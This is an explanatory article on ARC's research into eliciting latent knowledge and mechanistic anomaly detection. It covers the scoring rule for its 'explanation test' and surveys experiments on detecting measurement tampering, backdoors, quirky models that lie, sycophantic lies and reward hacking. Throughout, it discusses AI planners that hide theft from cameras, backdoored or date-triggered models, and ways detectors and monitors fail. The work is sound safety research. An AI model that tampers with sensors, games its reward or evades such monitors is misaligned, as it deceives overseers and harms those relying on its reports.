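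ARC wants a mechanistic explanation instead. The predictor's weights, the numbers fixed by training, determine its output for any input. So it should be possible to explain, without mentioning training, how this computation produces this pattern on this range of inputs.

The explanation depends on the predictor. A simple predictor might treat objects as basic and assume that they persist. A more complex one might simulate physics, in which case the image stays the same because photons keep bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms.

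ARC illustrates the test with a robber who swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image stays the same because the robber built the fake to reflect light in the same way. The usual explanation, that the atoms kept their arrangement, no longer applies. ARC argues that this explanation would fail even for an atom-for-atom replica, because atoms normally stay in place by resisting small disturbances, whereas the swap is a huge disturbance that happened to leave the same arrangement. If a robber somehow acted so that the diamond stayed on camera for the normal reason, ARC thinks we could plausibly define that action as not stealing the diamond.

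An explanation in this sense is weaker than a proof. Nobody expects to prove from the weights of a physics-like predictor that a diamond that is there now will probably still be there a second later. People don't need to understand the explanation, because an algorithm will use it. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) allows for explanations as large and incomprehensible as the network itself.

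In 2022 ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation". In its post, ARC assumes that researchers will find both a definition and the explanations themselves, then works out what the system could do with those explanations. The post mentions two candidates: causal scrubbing, a Redwood Research method for testing hypotheses about how a network works, and ARC's own work on heuristic arguments.

### The rule and a worked example

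An explanation of the trusted cases will usually contain many causes, and some may be bad because a little tampering slipped into the data. The engineers don't know which parts of the explanation represent the tampering, so ARC's rule assumes the worst.

In the simplest version, the causes don't overlap, and each accounts for a share of the safe appearances in the trusted cases. The engineers choose a number *e* that they are confident is larger than the total share of the bad causes. Any set of causes that explains at least 1 − *e* of the safe appearances is then "plausibly good", meaning that it could be the complete list of good causes. A new plan's score is the smallest fraction of its good appearance that any plausibly good set explains:

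*score(x) = min F(S, x), over all plausibly good sets S*

Here *x* is the plan, and *F(S, x)* is the fraction of its good appearance that the causes in *S* explain. The planner rejects plans with a low *F(S, x)*.

Suppose the trusted cases involve four causes and the engineers set *e* at 0.1%.

| Cause | Share of safe appearances | Score of a new plan that works this way |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | 95% | 1 |
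| An ordinary lock holds | 4.91% | 1 |
| Tampering | 0.05% | 0 |
| A rare good defence | 0.04% | 0 |

A plausibly good set must explain at least 99.9% of the safe appearances. A set without the lock explains at most 95.09%, so every plausibly good set includes the lock. By the same reasoning, every plausibly good set includes the cases where nobody interferes. These two causes together explain 99.91%, which is enough. The plausibly good sets are therefore these two causes alone, the two plus tampering, the two plus the rare defence, and all four.

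A new plan that relies on the lock scores 1 because every qualifying set explains it. A plan that relies on tampering scores 0 because some qualifying sets leave tampering out. The rare defence scores 0 for the same reason, even though it works.

The system rejects tampering here without anyone having told it which cause was tampering. But this also means it can't distinguish tampering from a good cause that is equally rare. Changing *e* doesn't help:

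| Value of *e* | Tampering | Rare good defence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.04% | Accepted | Accepted |
| From 0.04% to just under 0.05% | Accepted | Rejected |
| 0.05% or more, up to 0.1% | Rejected | Rejected |

The middle row shows the worst outcome, in which the system refuses the good plan and accepts the theft. The test's main drawback is that it rejects rare good defences, and ARC has sketched a fix that compares two sensors.

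If the bad causes together account for no more than *e*, the rule guarantees that a plan's score is no higher than the fraction that the good causes really explain. This is because the set of all the good causes then explains at least 1 − *e*, which makes it plausibly good, and the score is the minimum over all plausibly good sets. Suppose a plan has a 70% chance of stopping the robber with a lock and a 30% chance of hiding a theft behind a screen. The plan always produces a good picture, but its score is only 0.7. The rule resembles the earlier one of ranking plans by the lowest value they could have, except that the uncertainty is now about which causes are good.

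If *e* is too small, the guarantee fails. If tampering had made up 0.2% of the trusted cases and *e* were still 0.1%, no plausibly good set could have left it out, and every tampering plan would have scored 1. The engineers therefore need a reliable upper bound on how much tampering their data contains, including tampering nobody noticed. Using a weak AI to operate the vault in the trusted cases should help.

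The explanation also has to account for at least 99.9% of the safe appearances. If the best one engineers can find accounts for only 99%, the rule gives no score. But the explanation doesn't have to include every cause. One containing only the lock and the cases without interference would cover 99.91%, and all four kinds of plan would get the same scores as before.

The number of causes also matters. ARC imagines that the diamond's stable appearance has a billion equally important causes and that *e* is one in a billion. A plausibly good set can then leave out any single cause, so even an ordinary plan scores 0 if it relies on just one of them.

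ARC considers this kind of false alarm mild and manageable. Engineers could choose a smaller *e* if their data are clean enough. They could also have the AI produce a mixture of plans that rely on the causes in roughly their usual proportions, and score the mixture as a whole. With a thousand equally common causes and *e* at 0.1%, a single plan might score 0, but an even mixture of plans that used all thousand would score 0.999.

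### Why the sets must be like terms of a sum

ARC says the method depends crucially on which sets of causes the rule may consider. Choosing a set should be like choosing terms from a sum. The set can include the lock or leave it out, but the choice applies to every case that the lock explains. With 100,000 trusted cases, omitting the lock would leave 4,910 unexplained, far more than the 100 that *e* allows. So the rule can't drop the lock just to cast doubt on Plan A, which shuts a steel door.

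If a set of causes could single out individual cases, one set might contain every cause "except in the plan now under review". This set explains all 100,000 trusted cases, so it is plausibly good, but it explains nothing about the new plan, which therefore scores 0. Somebody could build a similar set against any plan, so the system would reject every plan, good or bad.

In its post, the Alignment Research Center describes the danger differently, warning that if sets can cherry-pick cases, there will always be a plausibly good reason that explains any given instance. That is true, but it doesn't affect the score, because the post's rule takes the smallest fraction explained. The danger under that rule is that some plausibly good set will always fail to explain the plan. The warning would suit a rule that took the largest fraction, under which cherry-picking would make the system accept every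 plan, including Plan E.

The wording therefore seems to be a mistake, and it makes the rule too cautious. The restriction on sets is necessary under either rule.

ARC acknowledges that real explanations usually won't divide into neat terms. If a robber faces two locks and either would have stopped him, there is no clear way to divide the credit between them. For the general case, ARC proposes "sub-explanations", which keep only some of the full explanation's mechanisms, and applies the same minimum rule to them. In 2022 it was quite optimistic that this would work, but it had not shown how to divide the explanation of a real network in this way.

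### The six plans under the explanation test

The explanation test avoids the human simulator problem because nobody trains a reporter to match people's labels. Engineers rely on human judgment to select the trusted cases and choose *e*, but afterwards the system checks only how the predictor produces its video.

This lets the planner distinguish Plan B from Plan E, which no threshold on a human simulator's confidence can do. The predictor predicts Plan B's video by modeling a diamond in the room, and Plan E's by modeling a screen in front of the camera.

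The test also checks how the predictor handles a plan, not whether the plan itself is unusual. ARC states the general problem in terms of a function *f* that gives a number for each input, such as the predicted probability of a safe-looking diamond. For a new input *x\**, the test measures how much of the difference between *f(x\*)* and the usual average comes from the normal causes. An ordinary-looking input counts as an anomaly if the model handles it in a strange way, but a strange input handled in the normal way does not.

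In the table, the trusted cases are those in the worked example, and the explanation is assumed to be correct.

| Plan | Why the predictor expects a good picture | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An ordinary lock holds the steel door shut | 1 | Accepted |
| B | An ordinary lock holds the robber after hundreds of actuator movements | 1 | Accepted |
| C | A defence absent from the trusted cases stops the robber | 0 | Rejected, though it works |
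| D | It expects visible interference | None | Rejected on the video alone |
| E | A screen shows a picture of the diamond | 0 | Rejected |
| F | It wrongly represents the second machine as harmless | 0 or 1 | May be accepted, wrongly |

Whether the planner accepts Plan B depends on how far back the explanation goes. ARC thinks an AI could often carry out solutions that no human could understand, as long as the mechanism that puts the diamond on camera stays the same. If the explanation covers only the lock and the light from the diamond, Plan B is familiar. If it also has to cover how the robber came to be behind the door, the long series of actuator movements may be new, and the score could fall.

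Whether the planner accepts Plan F depends on why the predictor predicts that the robber will fail. The predictor's internal state might represent the second machine as idle while an ordinary lock keeps the robber out. The safe-looking picture would then have a familiar explanation, so the plan would score 1 and the vault would build the machine that takes the diamond. The state might instead represent the machine itself stopping the robber. The planner would then reject Plan F because this kind of defence is new, even though nothing had detected the danger. In both cases, the test examines the predictor's explanation for its forecast, which can be wrong.

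### Heuristic arguments

To run this test, ARC needs a way to explain a computation that is too complicated for proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a kind of reasoning that mathematicians already use. If we know the average values of two quantities, *X* and *Y*, but nothing about how they are related, we can provisionally estimate the average of their product by multiplying the two averages:

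*E[XY] ≈ E[X]E[Y]*

They call this the presumption of independence. For example, a random whole number up to *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we treat "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" as independent, we expect about *N*/(ln *N*)² pairs of primes that differ by two. This estimate gives us a reason to think there are infinitely many such pairs, though nobody has proved it.

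New arguments can overturn the estimate. The same calculation for *x* and *x* + 1 gives the same number of prime pairs, but one of the two numbers is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. For *x* and *x* + 2, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. The most important correction is that if *x* is an odd prime, *x* + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime.

The paper proposes a program called a heuristic estimator to handle such arguments. It takes a statement and any number of arguments, and always gives a best guess. It starts with a default guess and revises it when somebody points out a new connection. A proof checker, by contrast, takes a statement and a supposed proof, and reports whether the proof shows the statement is true, shows it is false, or doesn't settle it.

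Christiano and his co-authors list six properties that a good estimator should have. It should give the right value for a constant, and its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the parts. It should respect proofs and ignore irrelevant arguments. Repeating or reordering the arguments should not change its answer. It should presume independence until there is a reason not to. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

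One of their examples shows why estimates need to add up correctly. Let *A* and *B* each be either 0 or 1, and suppose we can prove nothing else about them. A crude estimator might estimate each quantity as the midpoint of the range we can prove for it. It would give 1/2 for each of *AB*, *A*(1 − *B*), (1 − *A*)*B* and (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*). These estimates add up to 2, although exactly one of the products equals 1 and the rest equal 0. An estimator with this fault would be useless for the explanation test, since the shares it assigned to different causes could add up to 200%.

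Even a good estimator wouldn't become more accurate with every argument it considered. Somebody might point out a valid reason to raise an estimate that was already too high, when nobody had found a stronger reason to lower it. The explanation test could have the same problem if its explanation included some connections in the predictor and missed others.

At the end of 2022, ARC was dividing its research about equally between defining explanations, using them to detect anomalies, and finding them in trained models. It thought finding them would be hard and might well be impossible. It was still optimistic, partly because it had plausible approaches, and partly because every other method of eliciting latent knowledge seemed likely to fail on the same examples where those approaches failed. In those examples, training could not have produced a direct translator even with correct labels.

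### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more concrete goal, the matching sampling principle. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs and average the results. According to the principle, every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the size of the network, that lets an estimator do at least as well in the same time by reasoning from the network's structure. If sampling has time for 10,000 runs, its squared error will average one ten-thousandth of the variance in the network's output, and the estimator has to do at least as well.

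An explanation could state the answer without explaining it. ARC therefore requires a single explanation to help with many randomly chosen questions about the network, and judges the estimator by its average error across them.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it may not assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would give about 0.0001, because it uses the observed outputs for those 100 inputs and keeps the original estimate of 0 for the rest. It can give 1 only if an explanation shows why the other inputs should also produce 1.

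This matters most for events too rare to appear in a sample. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸, and sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate it. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total.

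In this plan, ARC would still use the explanation test, both to shape the AI's behaviour during training and to check its plans afterwards. Engineers would build a detector that flags catastrophic outputs and is robust enough that the AI could fool it only by deliberately trying to. They would then explain why the detector normally raises no alarm. During training, they would penalise the AI if the detector raised an alarm, and also if it stayed silent for an unusual reason.

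### What ARC has achieved so far

ARC's clearest result concerns untrained networks. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* had introduced cumulant propagation. Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution, beginning with averages, variances and correlations. The method calculates how the cumulants of a network's inputs change from layer to layer, without running the network on any particular input.

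*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) develops this method for randomly weighted multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks made of successive layers. For a fixed number of layers, it is guaranteed to beat sampling once the layers are wide enough. It also did well at a realistic size, with four hidden layers of 256 units each. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the best versions beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases reaching the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

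The new method can also estimate the probability of rare events. A million samples are almost useless for estimating a probability of one in 100 million, but with a similar amount of arithmetic, the method sometimes came within 30% of the correct value. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often took longer to run than sampling because ARC had not tried to optimise it for real hardware.

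The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes related methods for several mathematical problems, such as counting the solutions to random logic puzzles. The center has also launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random MLPs.

None of this yet explains a trained predictor. When a wide network has random weights, the numbers inside it nearly follow a normal distribution, so an estimator only needs to track the simplest departures from it. Training can make particular, more complicated departures important, and the estimator would then need advice about which ones to track. ARC hopes to update this advice at each training step but has not worked out how.

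Following the predictor's training may be necessary, not just convenient. Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center notes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing beyond what running it would. If a predictor's weights were scrambled like this, nobody could recover an explanation from them after training. Watching the structure form during training might avoid this problem.

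Winer, speaking only for himself, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's programme. He says nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or found serious evidence for it. He can't say how it would work, and ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it studies why models perform well.

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026, is more hopeful about the wider programme. In *Returning to ARC* he describes it as two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely true, is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was. ARC needs this to be true to explain large trained networks, but he gives it less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers'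 work obsolete.

Christiano still believes that explanations would let engineers train an AI on the causes of a good result instead of its appearance. He says ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently because he expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all.

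## Can current methods tell a normal cause from tampering?

On small artificial tasks, current methods can often separate normal results from tampered ones, but they become unreliable when the tasks vary. Nobody can yet find the explanations that ARC's test needs, so experimenters use substitutes. Most train a probe (a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input) or measure how unusual the activations are. None of the experiments below includes a planner that searches for plans the detector will accept.

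### A vault written in Python

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four datasets, one of which is a miniature SmartVault. Each example is a short computer program that starts with a diamond in a vault. A protector and a robber then each do something to the vault, and the program prints three measurements: the greatest shine of any object inside, the greatest hardness, and a description of the contents. All three come out positive in both of these cases:

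| | Diamond stays | Diamond stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Protector | Adds a piece of shiny glass | Adds a hard rock and rewrites two of the measurements |
| Robber | Takes the glass | Takes the diamond |
| Shine | 5, from the diamond | 5, whatever is inside |
| Hardness | 5, from the diamond | 5, from the rock |
| Description | Lists a diamond | Lists a diamond, whatever is inside |

Roger and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the measurements, which corresponds to the vault's predictor. They had 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. The trusted programs used only simple actions that never lead to successful tampering, so their measurements were always right. The diamond was safe and looked safe in 40% of the untrusted programs, and it was gone but looked safe in 10%. The detector's training data had no labels distinguishing these two cases.

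Roger and colleagues compared four elaborate methods with two simpler baselines. The first baseline trains a model on the trusted programs alone, in the hope that it learns to track the diamond. The second trains on all the measurements, in the hope that the model will be less confident when there is tampering. One of the four methods treats programs whose measurements disagree as failed tampering, and trains a probe to recognise them. Another trains a probe to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, on the theory that tampering will look more unusual than a real defence of the diamond.

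All four methods beat the baselines on the diamond programs. Roger and colleagues say in one place that none came close to a probe trained on the true answers and in another that all four did, so it is unclear how far the methods fell short of it. The researchers also made the test somewhat easier by leaving out programs in which the diamond stayed but the protector had tampered with a measurement.

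The methods did less well on the other datasets. One contained stories, written by GPT-4, about an AI that had a profit target and sometimes planned to forge a bank's website instead of earning the money. The probe for failed tampering did best but was far from perfect, and some baselines ranked the forgeries above the honest successes. In another dataset, the fake successes were faulty programs that happened to pass all their tests, and the simple baselines did better than the new methods. Roger and colleagues consider this dataset the closest of the four to a problem engineers will soon face.

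A probe for failed tampering has to be trained on examples of failed tampering. The early attempts that lead up to Plan E, the covert theft, would supply some, because the camera records the screen going up. The probe would then have to recognise the same trick when nothing shows on camera. The datasets of faulty programs and of edited texts had no failed attempts that left strong evidence, and Roger and colleagues think this makes the datasets considerably less realistic.

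### What a score means for a planner

These experiments usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen normal case and a randomly chosen tampered case in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A score well below 0.5 means the detector ranks most pairs backwards.

An AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a planner has to draw a line somewhere. Suppose the detector's scores for good plans and for tampering plans follow two bell curves of the same width, and the planner draws the line so that it accepts half of the good plans. With the earlier example's 100 protecting plans and 10,000 tampering plans, it would accept 50 good plans along with the following:

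| AUROC | Tampering plans accepted | Share of accepted plans that tamper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | About 1,170 | 96% |
| 0.95 | About 100 | 67% |
| 0.98 | About 18 | 27% |
| 0.999 | Fewer than 1 | 0.1% |

Under these assumptions, two out of three plans that the detector accepts lose the diamond, even though it has an AUROC of 0.95 and misses only 1% of the tampering plans. If its misses are independent, a search that comes across 300 tampering plans has a 95% chance of finding at least one that the detector accepts.

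The bottom row would be good enough, but it depends on the extreme tails of the bell curves, which small experiments can't measure. A detector that catches all 150 tampered cases in a test could still have a true miss rate of 2%, because a detector with that miss rate has about a 5% chance of catching all 150. At that rate it would accept 200 of the 10,000 tampering plans.

### Alice and Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a detector can notice that a model has stopped giving true answers. The researchers trained 96 "quirky" models, one for each combination of 8 base models and 12 sets of questions, to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when "Bob" appears. For example, a model accepts 30 + 41 = 71 when the prompt names Alice, but when it names Bob, the model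 accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it rejects 71 and accepts 81. The answers given under "Bob" stand in for tampering.

They trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. This resembles the vault's problem, where people can label only simple cases. The best type of probe had an average AUROC of 0.79 for predicting the correct answer. A probe that followed Bob's rule scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, so the best type recovered about three quarters of the gap between them. The models evidently still represented the right answer when they gave the wrong one.

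Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector. It recorded the usual pattern of the probes' outputs across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case was from that pattern. Its average AUROC for telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions was 0.95.

That result may be partly an artifact of the experiment's design. Every trusted prompt contained the name "Alice", so a detector could do well just by detecting that the name was missing. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used 16 names for each side and tested the detectors on names that were not in the trusted prompts. Detection became harder on most of the question sets, and much harder on some.

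Johnston and colleagues tried many detectors. Some measured how far the activations were from their usual range. Others estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the answer, or checked whether rephrasing the question changed the model's answer. The table gives the detectors' average AUROC and the best single result for two models.

| Questions | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
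|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Tone of reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The arithmetic results are excellent, but the average detector did no better than guessing on the tone of reviews, even though the Llama model had clearly learned to answer those questions differently for the two groups of names. The population results are harder to interpret, because the correct answers went from all "yes" in the easy questions to all "no" in Alice's test questions. The best figures also overstate how well detection would work in practice, since nobody could pick the best detector in advance without labelled examples of tampering.

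Combining several detectors may not help much. Across the question sets and layers, the AUROCs of activation-based detectors had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, so where one failed, the others usually failed too. Detectors that measured each part's contribution to the answer were more independent, but simply combining them with the activation-based ones brought no improvement.

The detectors did better when Johnston and colleagues let them use an unlabelled mixture of normal and quirky test cases. The best average AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.94 for Mistral and from 0.76 to 0.79 for Llama. They compare this to collecting anomalies as they arise, which would be too late if the vault had already lost its diamond. But the vault's predictor can process a million candidate plans before anyone carries one out, so engineers could collect unlabelled cases safely.

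### Testing for a shared mechanism

Unusual activations are only indirect evidence of an unusual cause. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) more directly addresses ARC's question of whether the causes in trusted cases also explain a new one. The method makes many small random changes to a network's weights and records how each change affects performance on the trusted cases and on the new case. If the network handles two cases with the same mechanism, changes that hurt performance on one should tend to hurt performance on the other. If performance on the new case varies independently of performance on all the trusted cases, the network is probably using a different mechanism for it.

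They tested the method on backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when a network's input contains a trigger. In one test, a language model replied normally unless a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer, when it became hostile. Four activation-based detectors had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.76, and the new method scored 0.98. Detectors that read activations can also lose accuracy when somebody trains a model to evade them. On a model trained this way, the four scored between 0.37 and 0.91, and the new method scored 1.00.

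These are the strongest results so far, but the language tests were easier than the vault in one important way. Anyone reading a hostile reply to an ordinary request would notice that it was abnormal. In the vault, the predicted video looks the same whether or not the diamond is there.

The image tests are a better match, because a network can label a picture "airplane" either because it shows wings or because it contains a planted pattern. On a scale where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 means a perfect defence, the method averaged 0.93 and the best earlier defence averaged 0.83. For each test, Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best score, which engineers couldn't do without labelled attacks. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the planted pattern, the method scored 0.63 and the best earlier defence scored 0.59.

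Keenan and colleagues have a theoretical reason to expect the method to work. Ordinary testing would expose a backdoor that disturbed the network's normal performance, so a successful backdoor should depend mostly on combinations of weights that can change without affecting normal cases.

That reasoning may not carry over to Plan E. Nobody planted anything in the vault's predictor, and it may use the same knowledge of light and lenses to forecast both a picture on a screen and the view of a real diamond. The two forecasts would then share much of their computation, and only a small part might depend on the important difference, which is whether the light comes from the diamond or from the screen.

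The method also needs trusted cases in which both the mechanism and the output are normal. Its accuracy fell only gradually when up to 5% of those cases contained the backdoor. It uses much more computation than activation-based detectors, so Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a detector that uses less computation, then using theirs to confirm suspicious cases. With a million candidate plans, the vault would probably have to do something similar, and the better detector would never check any tampering plan that the first one passed.

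### Probes for the truth

Instead of looking for anomalies, engineers could train a probe to report whether the diamond is there. Training the probe on trusted cases leaves the same ambiguity as training a reporter on them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a simple game. A prompt gives a language model the value of a flag, either 0 or 1. The model should report the true value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival.

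With an ally, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those cases could be tracking either. On a model that had learned to lie to rivals every time, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 in the final layer, which means it ranked nearly every pair of rival cases backwards. When Jayabahu added rival cases labelled with the true value, a new probe scored 1.000. The true value could therefore still be decoded from the model, but the first probe had learned something closer to the prescribed answer.

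Checking a probe on more trusted cases would not expose this. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes were both right on every ally case held back for testing, but on the same set of rival cases, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. The fix that worked in the game can't be used for the vault because it would require labelled examples of covert tampering.

Probing a different layer might help. In several of the models where the final-layer probe ranked cases backwards, an ally-trained probe scored 1.000 at an earlier layer. This fits Mallen and colleagues' finding that, in quirky models, middle-layer probes tended to follow the truth while later-layer probes sometimes followed the model's output. They propose using the earliest layer that does nearly as well as the best one on trusted cases, a rule that needs no examples of tampering. The evidence from the game is weaker than it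 looks, though, because the prompt states the flag's value and an early layer may just hold a copy of it, whereas a predictor has to work out where the diamond is.

Other failures come from training data that are too narrow. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) examined deception probes that scored above 0.96 on standard tests but did much worse when the style of the text changed. Training on more varied styles brought the average back to about 0.98, even for styles the probes had not been trained on. Engineers could do the same for the vault by varying the lighting, the rooms and the kinds of robber in their trusted cases, but the truth would still match what people believe in all of those cases.

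Truth probes also miss some kinds of falsehood. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.95 when probes for a large Llama model were tested on the kind of statement they were trained on. Probes trained on several other kinds of true and false statement failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. The problem was worse in chat models than in their base models, which suggests that the extra training changed how the models represent this kind of lie. This makes probes less promising for the vault, since a human simulator also gives the answer a person would believe.

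Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) report a more hopeful result in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a model to give hints about a particular word without ever saying it, then recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its activations. They present the work as a proof of concept, and a single hidden word is much less to recover than the state of a building.

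### Detectors that learn from labelled cheating

Detection is easier when researchers have examples of the misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained a monitor on the activations of two versions of a model, one taught ordinary tasks and one taught to exploit weaknesses in how its answers were scored. They then applied the monitor to versions trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data. The monitor's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with missed cases or false alarms, was between 0.76 and 0.96 for models trained on at least some exploits.

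That comparison treated GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers as ground truth. If GPT-4o missed an exploit that the monitor caught, the catch would count as a false positive. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the monitor detects exploits whose answers look fine, which are the ones that correspond to covert tampering.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a design closer to what the vault needs. It uses one probe for whether a model represents a programming solution as correct and another for whether the model expects the solution to pass an imperfect test. In the vault, these would correspond to whether the diamond is safe and whether it will look safe. The researchers can sort their example solutions into honest ones and exploits because they have a second, better test, but the vault's owner has no better test for covert tampering.

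### How easy are the test cases?

In one of the toy problems the Alignment Research Center proposed in 2022, a robot pushes rocks and a diamond around a grid while two cameras record colours and a pressure plate measures weight. A detector has to determine whether the diamond stayed in place or the robot pushed diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and a rock of the right weight onto the plate.

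ARC warned that such problems are relatively easy. In such a small world, a direct translator should be no harder to learn than a human simulator, so ordinary training on labelled cases should produce one. The same is probably true of the Python vault, where the truth is just whether a list still contains a diamond, and of Bob's arithmetic. Success on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a predictor whose concepts are very different from ours. Failures matter more, because a detector that can't distinguish Alice's judgment of a review from Bob's is unlikely to work on harder cases.

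ARC made an exception for methods based on anomaly detection. It thought these would have difficulty solving even the toy problems, but that one that did solve them would be fairly likely to work on harder problems. Keenan and colleagues' results are encouraging by this reasoning, although ARC considered backdoors much more artificial than the difference between a real diamond and a doctored picture of one.

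## How could a harmful plan pass the explanation test?

Today's detectors are unreliable, and Johnston and colleagues found none that worked across all their models and tasks. But some harmful plans would pass ARC's test even if engineers could find the correct explanation for anything the vault's predictor predicts. Most of the cases below are thought experiments, like ARC's own counterexamples.

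### Tampering in the trusted cases

The test treats whatever is common in the trusted cases as normal, and that could include tampering. For example, the planner would accept tampering plans if tampering made up 0.2% of the safe appearances and the engineers had set *e*, their limit on the total share of bad causes, at 0.1%.

The engineers could choose a larger *e*. When a plan relies on a single cause, ARC's rule amounts to scoring the plan 1 if that cause's share of the trusted cases is larger than *e*, and 0 otherwise. The table applies this rule to an invented set of trusted cases.

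| Cause | Share | *e* = 0.1% | *e* = 0.25% | *e* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | 95% | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| An ordinary lock holds | 4.25% | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| A cage traps the robber | 0.4% | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Tampering | 0.2% | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| A trapdoor opens | 0.15% | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |

Any *e* large enough to reject tampering also rejects the trapdoor. The engineers don't know that the true figure is 0.2%, so they will want a safety margin, and setting *e* to 0.5% rejects the cage as well.

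Cleaner data would be better. If tampering made up only 0.05% of the cases, setting *e* to 0.1% would reject the tampering and keep every defence in the table. Mark Xu, who developed the test with Christiano, says in an interview with Filan (2023) that he assumes a clean trusted set and that people might dispute this assumption. He argues that if a million cases contain no catastrophe, the true rate can't be much above one in a million, because otherwise somebody would have seen one.

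That argument works only for harm that people can see. Watching a million videos doesn't reveal tampering that leaves the videos perfect, so the engineers must base their limit on how they produced the cases, for example by having a weak AI operate the vault. But a weak AI will also find fewer good defences, so the planner will have fewer familiar ones to use.

Filan raises a harder example, in which the bad mechanism is present in every trusted case. Suppose an AI checks the date before each decision and behaves well only until day 50. If the trusted cases stop at day 40, the AI ran the same check in all of them, so the harm on day 50 might seem to have a normal cause. Xu replies that a proper explanation of the good behaviour must include the fact that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 it gives a different one, so the test raises an alarm. This seems right, but Xu admits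 that the test could, for the same reason, raise a false alarm over something as harmless as a new year.

### Harm that nobody asked about

Suppose a plan keeps the robber out with an ordinary lock and also cuts off the power to a hospital next door. The diamond is in the room and appears on camera in the normal way, so the plan correctly scores 1. The test checks only the diamond, so the harm to the hospital doesn't affect the score.

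Xu deliberately keeps the question narrow. He wants the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, but he doesn't mind why it is still in the room. That would let the planner use new defences, including some that people would object to. He also explains that the diamond stands for people who are alive, healthy and happy. A test that covered those people might well have detected the harm to the hospital.

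Engineers can therefore ask more questions, and the Alignment Research Center hopes to train a reporter that can answer questions about many related concepts. For the explanation test, each question would need its own sensors, trusted cases and value of *e*. If no sensor covers the hospital, the predictor makes no forecast about it for the test to examine.

Asking more questions also blocks more good plans. If each question wrongly rejects 1% of good plans, and the errors are independent, about 82% of good plans pass 20 questions but only about 37% pass 100.

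A wide set of questions may still work better against side effects than against tampering. Tampering directly produces the good picture that the planner selects for, whereas cutting off a hospital's power usually doesn't raise the score. The danger is greatest when the harm helps protect the diamond, for instance because the robber's drill runs on the same power supply. If the engineers then add a question about the hospital, the search may find another useful harm that the questions don't cover. No list of questions would reliably expose Plan F, because the predictor itself is wrong about the second machine.

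### When accepted plans become trusted cases

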